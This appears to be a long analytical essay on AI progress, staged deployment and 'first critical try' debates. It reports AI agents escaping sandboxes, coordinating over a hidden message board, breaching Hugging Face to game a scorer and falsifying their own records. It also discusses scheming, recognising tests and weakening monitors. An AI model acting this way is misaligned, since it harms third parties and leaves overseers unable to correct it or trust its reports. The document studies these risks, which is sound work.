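Some individual abilities rose much more abruptly over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The best model score was 0.5% in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

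AI Impacts' method can't express this as a sensible number of years, because the earlier rate of progress was almost zero. But the scores look less chaotic as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each score is treated as a success rate, the odds rose from about 1 in 200 to 0.43 in four months, and then to 1.7 in another six weeks, roughly tripling every month in both periods. Three scores from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and nobody could have projected this rate of increase in March, when there was only one score. Still, the scores are compatible with either fast, fairly steady progress or a series of jumps.

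A model's abilities can also improve without a new version. The 62.7% score used the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so it can be compared with the earlier scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Further training alone can have a similar effect, as it did for the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Developers who test only when they launch a new version could therefore miss a large improvement.

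### Why the index is smooth, and which measure matters

An index that combines many tests is smoother than its parts because their jumps rarely coincide. In a simple average of 40 tests, a rise of 60 percentage points on one test adds only 1.5 points. Scores on a single test also tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while the test is too hard, climb quickly, and level off near the maximum. As scores on one test level off, scores on another begin to climb, so the index keeps rising at a steady rate. Unlike a simple average, Epoch's method accounts for the difficulty of each test, but it also smooths out the sudden climbs.

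Individual abilities matter more than the overall index when deciding whether to release a model, because one dangerous ability is enough to cause severe harm. The public could receive what looks like an ordinary update, with a modest rise in the index, even though the model's chance of completing an attack has jumped from 3% to 52%.

Developers can still use the index to estimate roughly how much stronger overall next year's models are likely to be, and a sharp departure from the trend would be a reason to stop and investigate. But to anticipate a dangerous ability, they need to track the skills that make it up, ideally with tests that give partial credit. This works only if they know which skills those are. Anyone interested in missiles would have known to measure rocket speed, but before physicists discovered fission, no one could have predicted the atomic bomb from records of chemical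 explosives.

### Outrunning correction without a jump

Smooth progress can still be too fast for people to correct faults in time. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander compares such progress to Mount Everest. Its slopes are gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next, but nobody would want to ski down them.

Suppose again that it takes five months to find and repair a fault. Before April 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 3.3 points every five months. At the current rate, it rises by about 6.3 points. So even without a jump, the best score rises slightly more before a repair is ready than it did with o1-preview, one of the most notable releases of recent years.

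The forecast Alexander discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, is much steeper. Davidson predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. At an even pace, the share would rise by about 11 percentage points during a five-month correction, so a fault discovered when AI could do half of all jobs would still be there when it could do 60%. Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI being able to do all jobs, which is enough time for two such corrections in a row.

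## Whether lessons from weaker versions hold for stronger ones

One objection to staged deployment applies even if AI improves smoothly and each version stays in use long enough for people to find and repair its faults. People would have learned everything from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and would have to apply it to a system strong enough to cause one. If the stronger system differs in a way that matters, they may discover the difference too late to act on it.

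### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time an AI system could cause irreversible catastrophe if its safety measures failed. In a passage that Joe Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach people a great deal, but he worries that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. He thinks that if people could go back four years after every fatal error and try again, they would work out within a century which ideas succeed.

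In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe the same problem as a gap between Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, "because it would succeed". Readers quote this definition in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical essay by OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak.

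The supplement illustrates the gap with a colleague called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well, but he might do so even if he were dishonest and patient, because his neighbours can still beat him up and deny him the job. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament.

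Researchers could try to convince an AI in the laboratory that it has a real chance to take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if researchers know how the system's reaction to a fake opportunity compares with its reaction to a real one. That requires a theory of how its mind works, which can't be fully tested before the real opportunity arrives. The system may also have changed a lot by then, or built successors unlike itself. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* lists the same difficulty as one of its three obstacles.

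None of this requires a jump in capability. A system can cross the gap in small steps, from a situation in which an attempt to take over would fail to one in which it would succeed.

### Faults that trial and error misses

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, so researchers who want to reduce the danger should study the cases where it doesn't. These include a sudden jump in ability and a system that behaves well in order to deceive people. He thinks several less exotic failures are also likely.

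People can hide a fault while trying to remove it. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They can fix the errors or, more easily, make the program fail silently. If they choose silent failure, the dashboard shows fewer errors but the customers' experience gets worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. Wentworth believes this hides faults in the same way, because it removes some but also favours the ones that raters overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceptive.

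A fault can also look like success. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have shown only that benefit. The harm to people appeared after decades of use on a huge scale. OpenAI had a milder and much faster case in 2025, when users' approval of GPT-4o's flattery made a bad update look good. Wentworth, borrowing from Christiano, explains that a campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the campaigner soon finds out what works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice can't be learned this way, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good.

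Sometimes nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and its plans spread online. Somebody notices only later that the design is easy to turn into a bomb, although asking the model would have revealed this.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that behaves well only while it is weak. In a simple model from a commenter on Barak's essay, a system's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system makes an attempt once it believes the chance is 23%. It therefore behaves perfectly for 22 days before attempting a takeover on day 23. A system that weighed expected gains against expected losses would have roughly this cutoff if the loss from getting caught were three-tenths of the gain from success, since 0.3 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.23.

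The commenter then supposes that a cautious company tricks the system into overestimating its chances by five percentage points. The system therefore makes its attempt on day 18, when its real chance of success is 18%. The company will probably stop the attempt and can then study it, but it has accepted an 18% risk of losing control.

Some of these failures count more than others against the idea that lessons carry over. The dashboard, the petrol and the generator show that a stage of deployment can miss important faults, which would be a problem even if every later model were identical. People did eventually discover the harm leaded petrol was doing, and could then stop selling it. But if a system behaves well only because it is weak, more time with it may only make people more confident in a conclusion that will stop being true once the system is stronger.

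### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith thinks people use "first critical try" for several different claims, some of them harmless. The lack of a second chance is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drinks a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. For the same reason, a small experiment near a supervolcano may be reasonable even though an eruption could end humanity.

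People also sometimes succeed at very difficult things the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, for which engineers practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the core worry about AI is that no safe conditions are similar enough. That is separate from the claim that people must succeed on the first try, and it needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by arguing that an AI's incentives change once it can win. But how strong this argument is depends on what the AI wants, and Carlsmith leaves that question open.

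He also distinguishes between being unsure that a step is safe and needing great skill to take it safely. A developer might think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it is faking good behaviour to gain power later. If that kind of training turns out never to produce schemers, any way of proceeding would have been safe. But the developer would still have taken an extremely frightening risk, because it didn't know that.

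Carlsmith ties the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all of humanity by trying. AI systems could have this ability in four ways:

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI system, without help from others | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
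| A group of systems that can coordinate | All of them try together | Depend less on AI systems to restrain one another, and stop them from coordinating |
| Separate systems within a short time | Many seek power at nearly the same moment, for instance during a war | Very hard, because cutting communication between them is not enough |
| Separate systems over a long time | Many seek power, but months apart | Notice and correct each case before the next |

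Correction time also matters in the two rows about separate systems. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and an unrelated one does the same later. If people need five months to regain control, they can deal with escapes six months apart, but not with escapes a few days apart. A society that corrects faults faster can survive more of them, even if it gets no better at aligning the systems.

On this analysis, the first critical try does not have to coincide with a product launch. Carlsmith says people may not know when it is happening, and that a succession of systems might each have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last. Deployment itself could also bring it about. If companies need advanced AI to defend against advanced AI hackers, and armies need it to face other armies, then AI systems together will hold more and more power even if no single one could take over. The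 wide use that teaches people about AI can therefore also bring the critical try closer.

A safety case based on a model's weakness also involves a critical try. Suppose a developer releases a model because tests indicate that it could not carry out a catastrophic attack even if it tried. A mistake about the model's abilities would then be as dangerous as a mistake about its motives.

### Practice on the versions in between

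Barak accepts that AI may eventually be able to cause an extinction-level disaster, but he doubts that people will reach that point without having seen plenty of smaller disasters. He rewrites the story of Bob with many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last. They work first as interns, then senior staff, then managers of other Bobs, and perhaps as mayor of a real town and governor of a province. For the disaster to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes in his other work, which Barak finds highly unlikely. If people fail, he expects it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

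He also argues that as AI improves, the people defending against it will have better AI too, so a very strong system will not arrive in today's world. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their view immune to evidence, since they can dismiss any success with current models as belonging to Before.

The complaint is only partly fair. In the comments, one defender of the book said he would be moved by near-zero failure rates on safety tests that current models can already pass. For example, he wanted models that almost never lied in their reasoning or deleted a user's whole codebase. Companies promise to control these faults in much stronger systems, so he thought they should first show they can do so in current ones. But he admitted that even this probably wouldn't change his overall view.

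Another commenter explained more precisely how intermediate versions could fail to help. If AI systems can reliably hide their scheming at a level of ability well below the one needed to take over, researchers can study only schemers below that first level, and the lessons have to hold all the way up to the second. The schemers they catch may also be unusual because they were bad at hiding. As systems approach the level at which they can reliably hide, the results become hard to interpret, since a training method that seems to stop the scheming may only have taught the system to conceal it a little better.

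If Y comes first, the position is much better. AI systems would become dangerous while they were still bad at deceiving people, and people would see failed attempts before a successful one. Barak is in effect relying on this order. He agreed with the commenter that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expected useful results from current models, even if the finding is that the problem gets worse with scale. He also pointed out that there will be many copies of each model from several companies, so if all of them decide it is time to act, some will probably get caught.

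The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and investigators reconstructed what they had done, fit Barak's prediction that visible failures come first. They do not show where X is, because a system that hid successfully would not appear in the record. A member of the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of fast but continuous progress, told Barak he would be more reassured if a scheming AI took over its developer's data centre and got caught, more than once, before any AI was able to succeed. He didn't expect this, because he thought progress would be too fast.

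Developers would still need to learn from each version after passing the first critical try. One commenter compared alignment to a repeated game that people can lose only once. Suppose developers release 20 more versions after AI becomes able to take over, and alignment has a 2% chance of failing on each. The chance of surviving all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If experience with each version halves the risk from the next, the chance of survival stays at about 96% however many versions follow. This improvement depends on people actually learning, and a version that causes no trouble may teach them little, since they cannot tell whether its design was safe or they were lucky.

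Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is quite sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that no change before then will make a difference, and he says they hardly argue for this. By the time anyone can build a superintelligence, researchers may have worked with powerful AI for years and be used to seeing it do things they didn't intend. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk. Lawfare likewise lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions their book leaves unsettled.

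Shlegeris argues that intermediate versions make the outcome less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book, which seems right. He does not conclude that staged deployment is safe. He calls it unclear whether humanity will survive, and says that companies are not on track to justify confidence in powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that no earlier version can reproduce the final test exactly, but not how much the difference matters. As one commenter pointed out, a machine built in one country usually works in another despite the different conditions.

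### Using earlier versions to check later ones

Intermediate versions might also be useful for inspection. OpenAI looks for safety methods that improve as models do. It cites research in which AI-written criticisms helped people notice flaws they would have missed, and its use of o1's reasoning to improve that model's alignment. The company believes greater intelligence can help align a superintelligence, but adds that this is "not yet proven".

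*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by a MIRI staff member in a series that does not speak for the whole institute, criticizes this plan. It argues that an AI able to solve alignment may also be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows which ability comes first or how far apart they are, so a developer aiming for the useful level could reach the dangerous one before it has a solution. The research on AI-written criticism dates from June 2022, and a year later OpenAI itself said that people would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves and that its techniques at the time would not scale to superintelligence.

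A different problem is that people may be unable to judge the advice. In Wentworth's example, a medieval lord watches a stranger mix unfamiliar ingredients in a hole. One AI adviser tells him that the resulting powder will explode, while another says the process is a ceremony for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and listening to them debate won't help much. He could run an experiment, but he would have to make explosives in his own yard, following instructions from an AI he doesn't trust.

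The example is strongest when the lord must accept or reject the whole theory at once. A weaker model often gives more limited help with a stronger one, such as pointing to a suspicious line of code, which a programmer can check far more easily than find. This help becomes less reliable when no person can understand the line either, which is also when people would need it most.

Shlegeris objects that the book answers only naive versions of the plan to automate alignment research, though he concedes that the plan's supporters had barely published the better ones. A commenter on his post compared the plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, but after some thought considered it only "moderately crazy". By this comparison, the AIs doing the research would have to build the science that lets people trust a design before its first real test, and people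 would have to check that work with the science they have now.

Although OpenAI talks about learning from deployment, it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and it applies this warning to different training methods as well as to future models. A lesson from one model could therefore fail to hold for an equally capable model that was trained differently. OpenAI also warns against assuming that current training will produce alignment by default.

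The MIRI response argues that such uncertainty should stop OpenAI from going further, and compares the company's attitude to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that stressed doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. If there is a decent chance that superintelligence will cause extinction, the response argues, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI lists the dangers of its product, while the tobacco companies disputed theirs. But the response is right to put the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI's statement that its lessons are not definitive is a reason to study current models, but it doesn't show that those studies will be enough.

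### What recent models show

Barak and another co-author of OpenAI's research on scheming disagree about what a failure of alignment would look like. Barak expects it to have bad real-world consequences well before AI can take over. In the discussion of his essay, his co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall towards zero, which "will seem like progress". The co-author's reasons are that models will get better at recognising tests, and that companies will have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they can see without removing its cause.

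Some evidence supports the co-author's concern. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If models behave better when they recognise a test, tests of later versions will make those versions look better behaved than they are.

A rough calculation shows how much recognising tests could make a model's results look too favourable. In the extreme case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a fixed rate. If it is equally likely to recognise every test, raising the share it recognises from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured misbehaviour by 19%, while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests,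 where flags for serious misbehaviour roughly halved and attempts on forbidden targets stopped. Recognition alone could explain the end of those attempts only if Astra had recognised every test.

So the improvement is probably largely real, but the calculation has a weakness. A model may be most likely to recognise the tests with the most tempting opportunities, because those look least like ordinary work. Awareness would then distort the results that matter most for a critical try, and an average over all tests would hide the distortion. One experimental run is also weak evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra recognises a test, and the increased signs of recognition in that model suggest that the problem remains.

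Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI finds Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. If a future version's chain of thought mentions tests less often, the model may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising them without writing that down. Researchers face the same uncertainty when they search the chain of thought for deceptive plans.

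The decline in monitorability is a clear example of a lesson that holds less well for a stronger version. Developers had learned that they could find out a good deal about a model's intentions by reading its notes, but one generation later this method was less reliable. The decline also slightly supports Barak's view, because OpenAI measured and reported it while the method still partly worked. The company has since proposed tying its capability thresholds to how well it can monitor a model.

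A more encouraging example is the test with forbidden targets that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face and used on Astra. OpenAI carried over a way of looking for a fault, which may stay useful longer than a repair because people can tell that a test has stopped working on a new model if the model fails in some other way that they notice. However, the test cannot warn them about failures that nobody notices.

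None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. Sol and Astra differ in size, abilities and training methods, so Astra's better behaviour does not show whether the techniques used on Sol would have worked unchanged on a stronger model. To test this directly, a developer could use only earlier versions to predict how often each safety technique will fail on a new one, publish the prediction before training begins, and then compare it with the result. Poor predictions would show that lessons were already failing to carry over between versions that people could still safely correct. Even if the predictions were accurate over several versions, they would not settle what happens at the first critical try, where the incentives may change.

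## Risks that arise before release

A staged release controls who may use a model and when, but it has no effect on what happens while only the developer has the model. During that time, the model can do harm by itself, somebody can steal its weights, or the company can use it to speed up the research that produces its successors. Any of these could cause serious harm even if the developer follows every rule about releases.

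### The argument about internal deployment

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released.

The main reasons an AI company might keep its most capable models internal are economic. Researchers are its scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model could do their jobs, the company might earn more by running it as millions of extra researchers than by renting it to customers. Selling access would also help competitors. As models approach AGI, the commercial incentive could therefore shift from releasing them frequently to withholding them. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, seems likely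 to keep every earlier system to itself.

Stix and colleagues also expect internal models to have weaker safeguards and more power than public ones. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. Companies face pressure to loosen safeguards for staff because safeguards often make a model less capable, and faults that customers never see do less damage to a company's reputation. An internal model may also have access to enormous computing power and the company's code, and it might even have permission to change the systems that train and supervise its successor.

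In one scenario, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its research, and the model gains resources and access without anyone noticing. If the model also tampered with its successor, withholding the original from customers would not help, because the successor would already be flawed. In another scenario, AI speeds up research so much that a company gains enough power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders know what it has built.

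Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence. OpenAI has since confirmed that its internal models get access to company messages and source code. But the models must first pass an alignment evaluation, which is close to what Stix and colleagues recommended. They also wanted tiers of access for staff, an internal oversight board, confidential disclosure to government agencies and joint plans for emergencies.

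Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix released products, but internal use draws no such scrutiny, and most legal duties begin only at release. The law may reach further than that, since Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight. An internal model that speeds up research without evading oversight seems to fall outside that wording, although the self-improvement thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework do cover it.

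### An AGI that the public has not met

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August 2026 for TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, thought OpenAI was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that this figure was an internal estimate and that no scale exists for measuring such progress.

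Altman may have had GPT-6 Astra in mind. He expected Astra to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", which he called very AGI-like. If he meant Astra, OpenAI began releasing the AGI to the public eight days after the interview appeared. But the day before that launch, he told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. If the AGI is one of those, OpenAI's staff will work with it first, and everyone else will get access only if and when the company releases it.

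AGI could then arrive in small steps inside the company, with the public seeing only some of them. Stix and colleagues collected the few known delays between internal use and public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. If a developer's best internal models improved by 15 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, the current rate for the best public models, and the developer released each one after six months, its internal models would always be 7.5 points ahead of its public ones. That lead is larger than the step to o1-preview. If internal AI doubled the speed of research, the lead would grow to 15 points with the same six-month delay.

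A long delay isn't necessarily a sign of secrecy. OpenAI used the Voice Engine delay for safety research, and Stix and colleagues praised it for that. But delaying a release for safety lengthens the period in which only the company uses the model. Shelving a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not by itself end its use inside the company.

Business Today reports that Altman and Brockman have since said they strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI. Altman thinks companies have to guard against accidental transfers of control as well as deliberate ones. An accidental transfer would be easiest to miss inside a company, because each extra permission for a research model looks like a small convenience.

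### The model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods, and in May the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company tried the model internally, with limited access and under monitoring, the model often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually given up.

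In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the method and used it, as had a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the source. The harm was trivial because the model had leaked only a better way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not undo the leak.

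After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of those judgements is debatable, because the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replays are also a rough comparison, because the model does not do the same thing each time.

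OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". On this evidence it was right, because a small internal deployment exposed faults that the existing tests had missed, and the company noticed them itself and paused access.

On 20 July 2026, the day it published that account, it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and data.

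### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a stronger research model, which did most of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first called the stronger one a pre-release model. In its August technical report, OpenAI described that model as a prototype it had never intended to release. If so, safeguards that depend on a release decision would never have applied to it.

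OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards, because a developer has to see what a model can do without them to know how dangerous it is. The test therefore required a more dangerous configuration than ordinary customers would ever receive, and it could be safe only if the sandbox contained the models. A staged release depends on such tests. According to OpenAI, the guardrails in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

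The company's technical report gives the following sequence for 2026:

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 to 26 May | During training, left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June to 4 July | During a hacking test, took control of a shared internal service, which eventually crashed | Staff traced an alert to the test on 27 June, but decided it need not stop |
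| 5 to 7 July | | Took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet by another route and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 to 21 July | | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, traced it, told Hugging Face and went public |

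OpenAI had detected the fault by late May but failed to diagnose it. Staff saw the messages and the alerts, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the agents were working together. The repair closed particular weaknesses but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones, and the agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

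Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then examined how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

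Staged deployment usually treats a trial as small if few people have access. By that measure OpenAI's trial was tiny, but it had far more agents than most trials have users. If each of 20,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If the agents can communicate, that one can tell the rest. In Carlsmith's analysis, people protect themselves against a group of AI systems by stopping them from coordinating. That defence failed in July, when the agents coordinated without anyone at OpenAI noticing, though they were only trying to pass a test.

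Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, but they still wanted a passing score. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), said they were searching Hugging Face for the answers. METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even so, METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined it. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and they had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR checked. The falsifications were small, but investigators rely on those records to diagnose faults.

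METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also admits that the possibility of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

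In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. That makes it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one company's carelessness.

### Caught in time, or too late?

Supporters of staged deployment can treat these incidents as faults that developers caught while they could still correct them. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code, which is serious but far from catastrophic. OpenAI then based a test on the incident, and Astra passed it. OpenAI also became faster at responding. In July, it took its first steps to contain the break-in nine days after the break-in started. When another model escaped its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the training run in under three hours.

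The other reading is that the harm came before any release decision, and to a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Hugging Face also noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement when OpenAI named its models as the source, five days after the disclosure.

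The second reading fits the Hugging Face attack better. OpenAI's correction did almost nothing to limit the damage, because the attack wound down a week before OpenAI noticed anything. It wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR does not know. The harm was limited because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and because the agents were only trying to get a good score. Agents with a more dangerous goal would have had days to pursue it. The case of the long-horizon model fits the first reading, since OpenAI was watching a limited trial and somebody stopped it.

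The later improvements matter, but the September escape happened after two months of work on containment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

### Stages that begin earlier

A developer can start staging deployment long before release by giving a new model to a few employees first, and by limiting what the model can access as well as who can use it. In July, the users who mattered were other agents, so limits on people would not have been enough. OpenAI's plan after the attack therefore covers containment, monitoring, training and incident response. According to Business Today, Brockman said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

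An internal stage may still begin too late if the fault comes from training. OpenAI reports that the research model that led the attack had been trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It does not claim that this access caused the behaviour, but training may have rewarded the model for using that access. If so, the fault existed before the first hacking test in June.

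OpenAI has twice paused training for safety reasons. The first pause, in August, lasted two weeks. The second began in September, after the escape on the 20th, and covered the company's most capable models. OpenAI had resumed training them, without internet access, by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the pause lasted less than two months.

Whether the two-week pause was long enough depends on what OpenAI needed to learn. Cutting a network connection is quick, but finding out why a model misbehaves takes longer. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Two weeks is enough time to tighten security, but probably not to complete such an investigation. Companies also lose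 ground to competitors during a pause, which makes long pauses harder to sustain.

In September OpenAI also proposed that a safety case should come before further frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea from deployment to development, including training.

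A safety case reverses the burden of proof, because work starts only once somebody has shown why it is safe. Work normally continues until somebody finds a reason to stop. On 27 June, for example, staff decided that the test could go on.

It is harder to argue that training a model is safe than that releasing it is, because a model can't be tested before it exists. The developer has to rely on predictions from earlier models or on containment that would hold whatever the new model tried. The predictions may fail, as they would have for the long-horizon model, which broke out of a sandbox that had held its predecessors. Containment is safer to rely on, since a developer can cut a network connection without knowing anything about the model's motives. But a model that never leaves a sealed environment is not much use, so the developer eventually needs a new argument that it is safe to give the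 model access to real systems.

A safety case for the hacking tests that began on 26 June would have had to claim that the agents could not communicate or reach the internet. An internal team had seen agents in training do both a month earlier. Anyone who knew this could have rejected the claim, but the safety case would have helped only if the people writing it had asked that team, or if the team had been able to read it.

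## What happens when model weights are copied

OpenAI could stop the training run that escaped its network restrictions in September 2026 because the model was running on the company's own computers. When outsiders have a working copy of a model, the developer cannot shut that copy down.

### Three ways to lose control

A developer loses control of a model's weights if it publishes them or somebody steals them. Even if it keeps the weights, it can lose control of the model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival's model may learn only some of what the original can do, but it costs far less to build.

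| Correction | After publication | After theft | After distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring and bans | Companies that host the model can still apply them to their own customers | Work on the developer's customers, not on the thief | Work on the developer's customers, including any who are still collecting answers |
| Updated filters | Anyone running a private copy can leave them out | Protect only the developer's service | Protect only the developer's service |
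| Withdrawal | Platforms can delete their copies, but private copies remain | Ends the developer's service, while the thief keeps the copy | Ends the developer's service, while the rival keeps its own model |
| A safer new version | Reaches the users who choose to install it | Does not reach the thief | Does not change the rival's model |

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody could have done any of this if those customers had been running an open-weight model on their own machines. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation that downloads a model has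 to do its own logging, monitoring and access control. Criminals won't do this, even if organisations such as hospitals do it conscientiously.

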